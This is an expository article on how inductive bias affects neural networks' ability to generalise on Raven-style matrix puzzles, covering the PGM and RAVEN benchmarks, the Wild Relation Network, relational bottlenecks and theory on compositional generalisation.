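# Inductive Bias and Generalisation in Neural Networks for Visual Relational Reasoning

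## Matrix puzzles, inductive bias and the claim

Visual relational reasoning is the ability to work out how the things in a set of images relate to one another and to apply the same relation to unfamiliar things. Researchers who study it in neural networks mostly use matrix puzzles, which imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. A network trains on many of these puzzles and then has to solve new ones. Its success depends on the training data and on the assumptions its designers built into it, called its inductive bias. Researchers disagree about how much of this structure a network should have, and some hold that a network transfers what it has learned more reliably when its designers build in less.

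### A matrix puzzle, step by step

A matrix puzzle is a 3 by 3 grid of small images, called panels, with the bottom-right panel missing. The solver chooses the missing panel from a set of candidates, usually eight. Hidden rules govern how the type, size, shade, number or position of the shapes in the panels changes along the rows, and in some puzzles down the columns.

In their survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) explain the format with a puzzle that has three rules. Every row contains the same three shapes, all shapes within a row are the same size, and the shade of the third panel in each row equals the sum of the shades of the first two. The grid below follows these rules with made-up values, where higher numbers mean darker shades.

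| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | small triangle, shade 1 | small square, shade 2 | small circle, shade 3 |
| Row 2 | medium square, shade 2 | medium circle, shade 2 | medium triangle, shade 4 |
| Row 3 | large circle, shade 4 | large triangle, shade 3 | ? |

The solver can take one attribute at a time. Rows 1 and 2 both contain a triangle, a square and a circle, in different orders, so the missing shape in row 3 is a square. Size stays constant within a row, so the square is large. In rows 1 and 2, the first two shades add up to the third (1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4), so the missing shade is 4 + 3 = 7. Row 1 would also fit a rule in which the shade rises by one step from panel to panel, but row 2 does not. The answer is a large square of shade 7.

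Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built *RAVEN*, the collection of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles from which the survey took its example. They made each wrong candidate by changing an attribute of the right one. A solver that found every rule except the addition rule might therefore have to guess between a large square of shade 6 and the correct large square of shade 7.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple search program that solves every RAVEN puzzle. Given a symbolic description of each panel and the list of possible rules, it picks the candidate that satisfies the most rules. A neural network usually receives only pixels and, during training, the index of the correct candidate. From these it has to learn which attributes matter and which rules govern them.

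### Why researchers gave machines this test

Zhang and colleagues trace the idea of giving machines intelligence tests to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who proposed building one program that could take a standard test, and to early programs that solved geometric analogies and letter series. Those programs used hand-written rules that were hard to apply to other problems. Raven's matrices attracted later researchers because people's scores on them correlate with verbal, spatial and mathematical reasoning, even among highly educated people. The puzzles also contain no words, so the solver gets no hint from a question about which feature to attend to.

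Researchers also used these puzzles because computers can generate them in bulk. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million training puzzles in each of its eight versions. The generator chooses the rule before drawing the picture, so the experimenter knows the rule behind every puzzle and can keep chosen rules or values out of the training set.

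However, Barrett and colleagues point out that people who prepare too much learn tricks that work only on this kind of question, and a network trained on a million matrices has prepared far more than any person. A high score therefore cannot mean the same thing for a network as for a person. RAVEN had a cruder problem, since its original candidate sets let a network pick the right answer without processing the grid.

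### Inductive bias

A matrix puzzle does not define what counts as completing it. As Barrett and colleagues note, one could invent a reason for choosing any of the candidate answers, and the accepted answer is normally the one with the simplest justification. A learner faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because many solutions fit its training data equally well. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as what lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the data it has observed.

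*Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) gives a formal version that follows the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Let D be the training data, x a new case and A(x, D) the learner's prediction for it. The inductive bias is a minimal set of assumptions B from which, together with D and x, the prediction follows by logic:

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, D)

In the grid above, the data are two complete rows of shades, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 4), and the new case is a row that begins with 4 and 3. The data alone do not determine the missing shade, because addition fits them, but so does a list that pairs (1, 2) with 3, (2, 2) with 4, and (4, 3) with any number. Let B be the assumption that the third shade c is a weighted sum of the first two, c = w₁a + w₂b. The rows then give w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 and 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 4, so both weights must equal 1 and the missing shade must be 7. Two examples were enough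 because B excluded every other rule that fits them. If the true rule had been "the third shade is the first shade plus two", which also fits both rows, the missing shade would have been 6, and B would have led the learner just as certainly to the wrong answer, 7.

Battaglia and colleagues explain that an inductive bias gives up some flexibility so that the learner needs fewer examples, but a mismatched bias can hurt by constraining the learner too strongly. They say a bias can come from a prior probability distribution, a penalty on large weights, or the network's architecture, meaning the way its parts connect.

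Architecture matters most for matrix puzzles. In a fully connected layer, a separate weight connects every input number to every output number, so the layer assumes very little. A convolutional layer, the standard part of image-processing networks, slides one small set of weights across the whole picture. It assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A network with convolutional layers therefore doesn't have to learn separately what a triangle looks like in each corner of a panel.

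Pairwise comparison builds in an assumption about relations. The network that Barrett and colleagues designed for PGM turns each panel into a list of numbers, a vector. It takes the eight given panels plus one candidate, applies the same small network g to every pair of them, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second small network f, which produces a score for that candidate:

score = f( Σ g(y, z) ), summed over pairs of panels y and z

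The design assumes that comparing panels two at a time, with the same function for every pair, is enough to find the relevant information. The addition rule in the example relates three panels, so f would have to assemble it from g's outputs for pairs.

Attention, the main operation in transformers, also compares elements in pairs, but it turns the similarity scores between each element and every other into weights, then gives each element a weighted average of the others' contents. The operation does not favour neighbouring elements. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), transformers have a much weaker bias towards locality and translation invariance than convolutional networks, but they took the lead in large-scale image classification once training sets grew to as many as five billion images.

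### The claim

That history lends some plausibility to the claim examined here, that networks with weaker priors (inductive biases) learn more robust abstractions than strongly structured networks. An abstraction is a learned rule that does not depend on the particular shapes or shades in the training puzzles, and it is robust if it still works when those change.

The argument for the claim is that a designer's assumptions come from the puzzles the designer has seen. A network that depends on those assumptions may do well on one puzzle format and badly when the format or rules no longer match them, whereas a flexible network can represent rules that nobody anticipated. The argument against it, as the arithmetic in the previous example shows, is that a flexible network has more ways to fit the training data without finding the rule, such as memorising the list of shade pairs.

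Wei and Chen (2022), in *Multi-Viewpoint and Multi-Evaluation with Felicitous Inductive Bias Boost Machine Abstract Reasoning Ability*, found that networks solved Raven-style matrices efficiently when their bias suited the problem, whether by design or by luck. If they are right, we should measure how well a network's structure fits the problem rather than how much structure it has, and a network with little structure wins only when its rivals have the wrong structure. Results as recent as November 2026 are also mixed. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, found that a network with a strict built-in restriction did better than a transformer-based rival when training included very few objects, while transformer-based models did better on matrix puzzles with several relations.

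### Two meanings of "weaker"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "weaker", which the literature uses for two different properties of a network.

One is having fewer task-specific parts. A task-specific part, such as a module that compares rows and columns, builds in an assumption about one puzzle format. *Learning to reason over visual objects* (Mondal, Webb and Cohen, 2023) makes the best-known argument for doing without such parts. Mondal and colleagues noted that the strongest matrix solvers of the time relied on them. For example, the Multi-Scale Relation Network had the row and column layout built into its architecture, and the Scattering Compositional Learner assumed that each rule acts on one feature independently of the others. They replaced these parts with a component that splits each panel into objects, followed by an ordinary transformer, and reported the best results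 up to then on PGM and on the corrected version of RAVEN.

Their model still has plenty of inductive bias. It assumes that a scene can be split into objects, which is a strong assumption but a general one that could help with many kinds of image. The model also builds in some of the matrix format by tagging every object with the row and column of its panel and scoring the candidates one by one. Its success is evidence that a general assumption can replace several narrow ones, which is a more modest conclusion than that networks do better with fewer assumptions.

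The other property is a looser restriction on the functions a network can learn. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes hard restrictions, which rule out some solutions, from soft preferences, which make some solutions more likely without ruling any out. His example of a hard restriction is convolution, which can be obtained from a fully connected network by deleting the long-range connections and forcing the remaining ones to share weights. A soft version would keep all the connections but add a training penalty that grows as the network departs from the convolutional pattern, so the network could still depart from it where that fit the data better.

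Wilson argues for flexible networks with soft preferences for some solutions over others. He says explicitly that these preferences are necessary, because a flexible network without them will often overfit, matching the training data but failing on new cases. His position therefore supports loosening restrictions but not removing inductive bias.

A network with few specialised parts can still be very strict in what it can learn. The Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet) is an example. Kerg, Lajoie and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, designed it to be as simple as possible, removing the external memory and recurrent controller of an earlier model. CoRelNet turns each object into a vector and puts the similarity of every pair of vectors in a table. A small, ordinary network then takes the table as input and outputs the answer.

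That last network receives only the table. If the objects are dog, cat, dog, the table records that the first and third match and that the second differs from both. Plane, car, plane yields essentially the same table, so a network that has learned the pattern "A, B, A" from animals can immediately apply it to vehicles, but it cannot learn anything about dogs. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) call any mechanism of this kind, which passes only relations between objects to the reasoning stage, a relational bottleneck.

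Kerg and colleagues compared CoRelNet, which passes on only the similarities between objects, with a transformer, which also passes on the objects' contents. They trained the networks on one family of shapes and tested them on another, using small grid tasks simpler than full matrix puzzles. One task was to judge whether two rows followed the same pattern. CoRelNet answered 97.7 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly, while the transformer, at 50.3 percent, was at about chance. Another task was to judge whether two objects shared their colour, their shape, both or neither. On this task the transformer reached 89.1 percent and CoRelNet 47.2 percent. A likely explanation is that CoRelNet's single similarity score per pair, which helped it transfer row patterns to new shapes, cannot record agreement in colour separately from agreement in shape.

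An experiment comparing CoRelNet with a more elaborate network can thus look like support for the claim because the simpler network performs better, but CoRelNet is also the more tightly restricted of the two. Anyone citing a result for or against the claim has to state which property the experimenters varied.

### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

The similarity between the test puzzles and the training puzzles also matters. Suppose a network has trained on puzzles like the one above. The easiest test uses new grids with the same rules, shapes and shades. A network that relied only on the list of shade pairs would do well on this test if training had covered most of the pairs, so a high score is weak evidence that the network found the addition rule.

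Harder tests use out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training data in a defined way. The values may be new, as when a network trains on light shades and has to add dark ones. The combination of rule and attribute may be new, as when training includes addition of sizes and progressions of shade but never addition of shades. The rule itself may also be new, such as exclusive or (XOR), where the third panel contains the shapes that appear in exactly one of the first two. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another.

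The gap can be large. On one version of PGM, the pairwise-comparison network of Barrett and colleagues solved 69.3 percent of new puzzles whose sizes and shades came from the training range. It solved 17.2 percent when the values came from the upper half of the scale, which training had left out. Random guessing among the eight candidates would give 12.5 percent.

People's ability to transfer rules is also limited. Barrett and colleagues expect that someone who can apply the exclusive-or operation to the colour of lines would have almost no trouble applying it to the colour of shapes, but might well be unsure what it means for the sizes of a set of objects.

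## Theory: when a built-in assumption helps transfer and when it blocks it

Training data alone cannot determine the answer to a puzzle whose rule never appeared in training, just as the two complete rows of shades could not determine the missing shade. The architecture, training objective, selection of data or training procedure must determine which of the solutions that fit the data the network learns, so even a network with a "weaker" bias still has one.

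### Functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each input is three binary digits, and the correct output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs.

| Input | Correct output | Used for |
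|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | training |
| 001 | 1 | training |
| 010 | 1 | training |
| 011 | 0 | training |
| 101 | 0 | training |
| 111 | 1 | training |
| 100 | 1 | test |
| 110 | 0 | test |

Four functions fit all six training examples, because each of the two remaining outputs could be 0 or 1. A learner with no preference among the four would get half of the test outputs right on average. Li trained an ordinary fully connected network 25 times, and every time it got all the training examples right and both test examples wrong. So the network did have a preference, and it was wrong for this task. Judging by the table, it may have been a preference for giving similar inputs similar outputs. The input 100 differs by one digit from 000 and 101, which both have output 0, and 110 differs by one digit from 010 and 111, which both have output 1, so a network with this preference would get both test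 examples wrong.

Li's second network first combines the first two digits into an intermediate value and then combines that value with the third digit. During training, noise and a penalty on large values push the intermediate value to carry as little information as possible. This network got both test cases right in every run. Accuracy fell back to zero when Li removed the two-step structure, the noise and penalty, or the training examples 001 and 011.

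Li also proved a general theorem about tasks that recombine familiar parts, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. On such tasks, a network is guaranteed to transfer if and only if its steps match the steps of the task and its intermediate values distinguish everything the task needs distinguished and nothing more. The "only if" half assumes that no guarantee is possible unless each part of the network received its test inputs during training. A network that breaks the conditions might still transfer by luck. Applying the theorem is also demanding, because designers have to know the steps of the task before they build the network.

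Same-or-different judgements show the problem from another side. Tell people that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad, and most will say that YY is good and YZ is bad. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, proved that many learners cannot do this. Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives the word w after training on the data D, and let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in a word's second position. The proof needs two conditions:

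- τ(D) = D. This holds because no training word contains Y or Z.
- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). The learner has no built-in reason to treat Y and Z differently, so swapping them everywhere changes nothing.

It follows that L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY), so both words get the same rating.

Whether a network meets the second condition depends on how its designers encode the letters. If each letter has its own position in a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere, standard networks meet it. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained such networks on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and on 48 mismatched ones, and the ratings of words with Y and Z showed no pattern. They then gave each letter a code with three ones, so different letters could share parts of their codes. The same networks now rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though not reliably. The useful assumption lay entirely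 in the input code. In a network for matrix puzzles, the image encoder, which turns pixels into vectors, produces this code, so changing the encoder can alter transfer even if the reasoning part stays the same.

### Other sources of bias

The training objective also affects transfer. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that image generators trained with continuous objectives could produce combinations of factors absent from training, while a generator trained to predict discrete categories could not. Bias can also be learned from other tasks. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, showed that a learner which samples enough related tasks can find a set of candidate solutions that also works well on new tasks of the same family. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) notes that researchers often credit the optimiser, the procedure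 that adjusts a network's weights, with favouring simple solutions.

These influences remain even when a model is flexible enough to fit anything. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which keep their features fixed and train only a final weighted sum. Such models approximate some wide neural networks and are easier to analyse. Suppose each input has two parts, z₁ and z₂, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. On the training data the model can compute

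f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

and the last term lets it memorise any answer for any pair. For a pair that never occurred in training, the last term has learned nothing and drops out, leaving f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

That is enough for adding two numbers, so a rule of addition can transfer to new pairs, but it is not enough for judging whether two items belong to the same class. Let p and p′ belong to one class and q and q′ to another. For any f₁ and f₂, the scores of the matching pairs (p, p′) and (q, q′) have the same sum as those of the mismatched pairs (p, q′) and (q, p′), so the model cannot rate both matching pairs high and both mismatched pairs low. More parameters would not help, because the model already fits every training pair and the limit concerns new pairs.

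Lippl and Stachenfeld also found failures on tasks that the model can represent. In one, called memorisation leak, the model partly memorises its training examples even after extracting the right rule. In another, called shortcut bias, it relies on a feature that happened to correlate with the answer in training. Their theory matched the behaviour of convolutional networks and vision transformers on tasks with the same structure.

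### Flexibility against data

Built-in assumptions reduce the number of examples a model needs but make it less flexible. Baxter explains that the set of candidate solutions has to be large enough to contain a good one and small enough to search with a reasonable amount of data. Battaglia and colleagues point out that structured methods were especially valuable when data and computing were expensive. Once data became cheap, it made sense to give up some efficiency for flexibility.

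Wilson uses a standard result from learning theory that puts numbers on this exchange. Before training, assign every candidate solution h a probability P(h), higher for the solutions the learner prefers. With n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where errors count as 0 or 1:

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

With δ = 0.05 and the last term limited to at most 0.05, about 2,000 examples are enough if the learner gave its eventual solution a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰. If that probability was 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the formula gives about 14,500. The number of solutions the network could represent does not appear in the formula, so a very flexible network can have a good guarantee if it gave its eventual solution a high enough prior probability. This is the mathematical core of Wilson's case for flexible models.

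However, the "true error" is the error on new examples from the same source as the training data, so the formula guarantees nothing about a rule left out of training, no matter how large n is.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) show how much this matters in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. They trained networks to draw an image of two simple shapes from a description of each shape's position, type, size and colour. One network was monolithic, with no division into parts, while the other drew each shape separately and then combined the drawings. The scores below are R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average image.

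| Training data | Monolithic network, all combinations | Compositional network, all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of the two shapes | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| One shape always in a fixed base form | −0.500 | 0.951 |

The built-in division helped little when training sampled all kinds of combinations. When one shape always stayed in its base form in training, the monolithic network still scored 0.948 on the kinds of combinations it had trained on but failed badly on the rest.

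The simplest case explains why the division works. If the image is the sum of two separate drawings, and b₁ and b₂ are the base forms, then

f(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁, b₂) + f(b₁, z₂) − f(b₁, b₂)

Every term on the right occurs in training, so assuming a sum determines every new combination. A plain sum is wrong when one shape can hide another. Wiedemer and colleagues proved that transfer still follows if the network has the correct rule for combining the drawings and training shows enough of each shape, including every pixel of the hidden one at least once.

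Research on symmetry addresses the same question about data with larger networks. An equivariant network has a symmetry built in, so that rotating its input, for example, rotates its output in the same way. Designers can instead use data augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the training examples. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found that augmentation largely closed the gap in data efficiency, but the equivariant transformer still beat the ordinary one by a similar factor at every computing budget tested. This is evidence against the common view that built-in structure matters only when data are scarce. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), the augmented model never reached the target accuracy in conditions where the equivariant one did. The equivariant model had an advantage in that comparison because it in effect averaged over all transformed versions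 of each test input, while the augmented model processed only one.

The closest parallel to a held-out rule is an experiment in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), where training covers only a narrow wedge of orientations. An exactly equivariant network generalises from these to all other orientations by construction, while a plain network's architecture gives it no way to do so. Earlier, augmentation over every orientation had closed the gap in task performance, though it never made the symmetry exact. Data can replace a built-in assumption when they cover the cases being tested, but a held-out split is designed to prevent that coverage.

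### The 29 rule triples of PGM

PGM lets us count what an assumption contributes. Barrett and colleagues describe each puzzle's rules as triples of a relation, an object type and an attribute. There are five relations: progression, XOR, OR, AND and consistent union. In a progression, values rise along a row or column. XOR, OR and AND apply a logical operation to the contents of two panels to produce the third. In a consistent union, the three panels draw on a common set of values. Two object types (shapes and lines) and five attributes would give 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 triples, but the generator allows only 29.

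| Object and attribute | Relations admitted | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Shape size | all five | 5 |
| Shape colour | all five | 5 |
| Shape type | all five | 5 |
| Shape position | XOR, OR, AND | 3 |
| Shape number | progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Line colour | all five | 5 |
| Line type | XOR, OR, AND, consistent union | 4 |

In PGM, shapes account for 20 triples and lines for 9. Lines have no size, number or position, and the generator leaves out combinations that make little sense, such as a progression on line type.

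For one test condition, Barrett and colleagues kept seven triples out of training, leaving 22. They chose the seven at random so that each attribute appeared once. The number fits if shape and line attributes count separately, as in the table's seven rows.

A learner that treats every triple as a separate skill has 29 skills to learn and no data on seven of them. Nothing it learns about the progression of sizes affects how it handles the progression of line colours, so it can only guess on the held-out triples.

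A learner with shared parts has one part for each relation and one for each row of the table, 12 in all. For a row of panels p₁, p₂, p₃ it computes

score = R_progression( A_line colour(p₁), A_line colour(p₂), A_line colour(p₃) )

where A reads off the values and R checks the relation. If the progression of line colours is held out, R can still learn what a progression is from sizes, and A can learn to read line colours from puzzles with XOR. Every attribute keeps at least one relation in training, and only a very unlikely draw would remove all the triples of any one relation. So the 12 parts are nearly certain to have training data, and the learner can assemble the missing triple.

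This requires the assumption that a relation works the same way on every attribute. Some architectures build this in, such as the Scattering Compositional Learner (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020), which applies the same relation network to every attribute. Sharing R is not enough unless the attribute parts also encode their values in the same way. If sizes are encoded as numbers from 0 to 9 and line colours as numbers from 50 to 59, R receives inputs it was not trained on, which Li's premise rules out.

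Building in a separation of attributes can help a model with new combinations of familiar attribute values, but not with unseen values. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models to name the attributes of images. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none could handle attribute values missing from training. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of attributes that a test image shared with its nearest training image. Their own design, which separates attributes, improved accuracy by 23 percent over standard networks while increasing parameters by 16 percent, whereas using a separate network per attribute increased them by 600 percent.

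### When the assumption is false

PGM itself contains a case where the shared-parts learner would struggle. Suppose the held-out triple is a progression on shape type. The remaining relations for shape type are XOR, OR, AND and consistent union, which depend only on which types are present. So although the learner would know what a progression is, it would never see in training how the types are ordered. The generator lists them as circle, triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, octagon and star. If progressions follow that list, the learner could recover the order by counting corners, but its training would give it no reason to prefer corners to, say, area.

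An assumption can also be wrong. Suppose that in a version of PGM, progressions make shapes darker and lines lighter, while the attribute parts always assign higher numbers to darker shades. A single progression part must then treat 2, 4, 6 the same way for shapes and lines, so it will be wrong about one of them. If the five progression triples are equally common, it will miss at least a fifth of the puzzles whose candidates include both the darker and the lighter version.

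Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved a general bound of this kind for symmetries. Their motivating example is a digit classifier that ignores rotations by 180 degrees, which is harmless for 0 but makes 6 and 9 indistinguishable. Such a classifier does best by giving all the inputs it cannot tell apart the label that is most common among them. In one of their worked cases, the symmetry forces the classifier to give the same label to two inputs whose correct labels differ and whose probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, so its error is at least 0.3 however much training data it has.

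A soft preference avoids this floor. Wilson illustrates this by fitting a curve with a high-order polynomial, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, and adding a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, which penalises higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line; otherwise, the fit uses higher powers. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on both small and large training sets. Wilson also cites work in which networks with a soft preference for symmetry often matched networks with a hard constraint when the symmetry was exact, and did much better when it was approximate or absent.

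Some researchers doubt that the distinction between hard and soft inductive biases is meaningful. The linguists Rawski and Heinz point out that every learner has a hard limit because it can only consider some fixed class of computable solutions. In reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), from a debate about language models, accepts this but argues that in large networks the limit matters less than the network's preferences among the solutions within it. The same point applies to transformers trained on matrix puzzles, which can represent a vast number of solutions but learn only some of them.

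Softness has a limit of its own on held-out rules. Replace the single progression part with a separate one for each attribute a, with weights θₐ, and add a penalty for differing from a common centre θ̄:

loss = Σ Eₐ(θₐ) + λ Σ ‖θₐ − θ̄‖²

Here Eₐ is the training error on progressions of attribute a, and λ sets the strength of the preference. When the training data contradict the shared rule for some attribute, that attribute's weights can move away from θ̄. A held-out triple has no error term, so only the penalty applies, and its minimum is at θₐ = θ̄, the shared rule. With the ordinary penalty on large weights, ‖θₐ‖², the minimum would be at zero, and the part would give every row the same score.

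In the imagined version of PGM, the soft learner handles puzzles whose lines grow lighter if training includes such puzzles. If training excludes them, it predicts that the lines will grow darker, as the hard-wired learner does.

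## What the benchmarks test: held-out splits in PGM and answer sets in RAVEN

A benchmark score depends on which puzzles the designers kept out of training and which wrong answers they offered beside the right one. PGM's eight versions keep different things out of training, so PGM is the main source of evidence on whether networks transfer rules. RAVEN has no such versions. Researchers have repaired its flawed answer sets, but many RAVEN scores, including some that seemed to show the value of built-in structure, predate the repair.

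### How PGM makes a puzzle

The program that Barrett and colleagues wrote for PGM makes a puzzle in four steps:

1. It draws between one and four rule triples, such as progression on the colour of shapes.
2. For each attribute that a triple governs, it picks values that obey the relation. Colour and size have ten values each, and a progression requires values that rise along the rows or columns.
3. It fills in the attributes that no triple governs. Either it keeps an attribute constant across the grid, or it varies the attribute at random while avoiding values that would create an extra rule by accident.
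4. It draws the panels.

The random variation in step 3 is a distraction like those in Raven's harder matrices. For example, a solver may have to work out that the changing shades are irrelevant and that the rule concerns the number of shapes.

The program never combines a rule on the number of shapes with a rule on their positions, because an XOR rule on positions already determines how many shapes the third panel contains. It allows almost every other combination, but Zhang and colleagues counted an average of only 1.37 rules per PGM puzzle, so well over half must have just one.

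### The eight splits

Each split has 20,000 validation puzzles, which follow the same restrictions as its training puzzles, and 200,000 test puzzles, which contain whatever the split holds out. Validation accuracy therefore shows how well a network handles familiar material, and the drop from validation to test shows roughly how much the held-out material lowers its accuracy.

| Split | Training puzzles | What is new at test time |
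|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Any of the 29 triples | Only the individual puzzles |
| Interpolation | Colours and sizes from the even positions on their scales | Colours and sizes from the odd positions |
| Extrapolation | Colours and sizes from the lower half of their scales | Colours and sizes from the upper half |
| Held-out triple pairs | 360 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | At least one of the other 40 pairs |
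| Held-out attribute pairs | 16 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | Rules on both attributes of one of the other four pairs |
| Held-out triples | 22 of the 29 triples | At least one of the other seven |
| Held-out line type | No rules on line type | At least one rule on line type |
| Held-out shape colour | No rules on shape colour | At least one rule on shape colour |

The 29 triples form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs, and the ban on combining number with position removes 2 × 3 = 6 of them, leaving 400. The seven attributes in these triples, with shapes and lines counted separately, form 21 pairs, and the same ban removes one, leaving 20.

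Holding out an attribute pair removes much more from training than holding out a triple pair. If the attributes are shape size and line colour, each takes five relations, so training loses 25 triple pairs. A training puzzle may have a rule on shape size or a rule on line colour, but never both, according to the documentation from TensorFlow, a machine learning library whose dataset collection includes PGM. In the triple-pair split, training might exclude progression on shape size together with XOR on line colour, but still include progression on shape size together with AND on line colour.

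Both pair splits test whether a network can handle two familiar rules in a new combination. The held-out triples are a harder test because the rule itself is new, though its parts are familiar. Barrett and colleagues wrote in an article for DeepMind, their employer, that a network trained on progressions only in the colour of lines would show some grasp of progression in general if it then solved progressions in the size of shapes.

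The two held-out-attribute splits remove the five triples on shape colour or the four on line type. When the shape-colour triples are removed, the remaining training puzzles still contain shapes of many shades. By step 3 above, those shades are always constant or random, so in 1.2 million puzzles shape colour never helps to find the answer, and a network does best by ignoring it. At test time shape colour does matter, and the network has to apply a known relation to an attribute that was never useful in training, which is hard for any learner that has seen only the training set.

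### The Wild Relation Network

Barrett and colleagues named their pairwise-comparison network the Wild Relation Network (WReN) after Mary Wild, who helped her husband, John Raven, develop the matrices. In its basic formula, g compares pairs of panels and f turns the summed comparisons into a score. The formula omits a few steps that matter for transfer.

In WReN, a small convolutional network turns each 80-by-80-pixel panel into a vector, and the model adds a tag for the panel's place in the grid. The eight given panels and one candidate make nine vectors, which form 81 ordered pairs if each panel also pairs with itself. WReN scores all eight candidates with the same weights and chooses the one with the highest score.

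Besides its assumption about pairs, WReN has a second built-in assumption, that a candidate's score should not depend on the other candidates. It has no component for rows or columns and no separate channels for size, colour or number.

Barrett and colleagues partly separated the effects of the two assumptions. On the neutral split, a standard image network, ResNet-50, solved 42.0 percent of the puzzles when given all 16 panels at once. Wild-ResNet, a version that scored one candidate at a time, solved 48.0 percent, and WReN, which also compared panels in pairs, solved 62.6 percent. Separate scoring accounted for about 6 points and pairwise comparison for about 15, although WReN and Wild-ResNet also differ in other ways.

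The 62.6 percent is an average over uneven results. On neutral puzzles with a single rule, WReN solved 80.1 percent when the rule concerned the number of shapes and 26.4 percent when it concerned size. It solved 78.3 percent of those with rules on lines and 46.2 percent of those with rules on shapes. The relation mattered less, with OR easiest at 64.7 percent and XOR hardest at 53.2 percent. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble seeing small differences in size. When they removed the distracting variation from the puzzles, overall accuracy rose to 78.3 percent.

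WReN often failed on rules it had trained on, and at least some of those failures probably came from its image encoder. A failure on a held-out rule could have the same cause.

### WReN's scores beside a network that never sees the puzzle

The right baseline can be higher than the 12.5 percent that guessing gives, because the program that generates the wrong answers may leave a pattern in them that a network can learn without looking at the grid. Barrett and colleagues checked for this on every split by training a ResNet-50 on the eight candidate answers alone, a procedure called a context-blind test.

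| Split | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Context-blind network, test | WReN's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 22.4 | 40.2 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 18.4 | 46.0 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 15.0 | 26.9 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 14.1 | 3.1 |
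| Held-out line type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

All figures are percentages, apart from the last column, which is in percentage points.

The candidates do leak a little information in the neutral split, where the blind network scored 22.4 percent. Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, repeated the test with a smaller network and found that the leak is worst in puzzles with rules only on lines. Their blind network solved 33.8 percent of these, compared with 14.7 percent of puzzles with rules only on shapes and 18.6 percent overall.

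WReN's leads on the two pair splits support Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that it learned to combine rules rather than memorise each combination as a separate pattern. Its 7.4-point lead on held-out triples is much less impressive. With 200,000 test puzzles, chance variation in the sample is below a tenth of a point, so it can't explain this network's lead, though another training run might give a different figure. But the network still got four puzzles in five wrong. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) point out in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* that these test puzzles can also contain familiar rules, so some of the network's correct answers may not have come from the held-out rule.

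On this split, WReN behaved much more as if it had learned the 29 triples as separate skills than as if it had learned the 12 parts they share. This fits its design, which does not require g to treat a progression of sizes and a progression of line colours alike.

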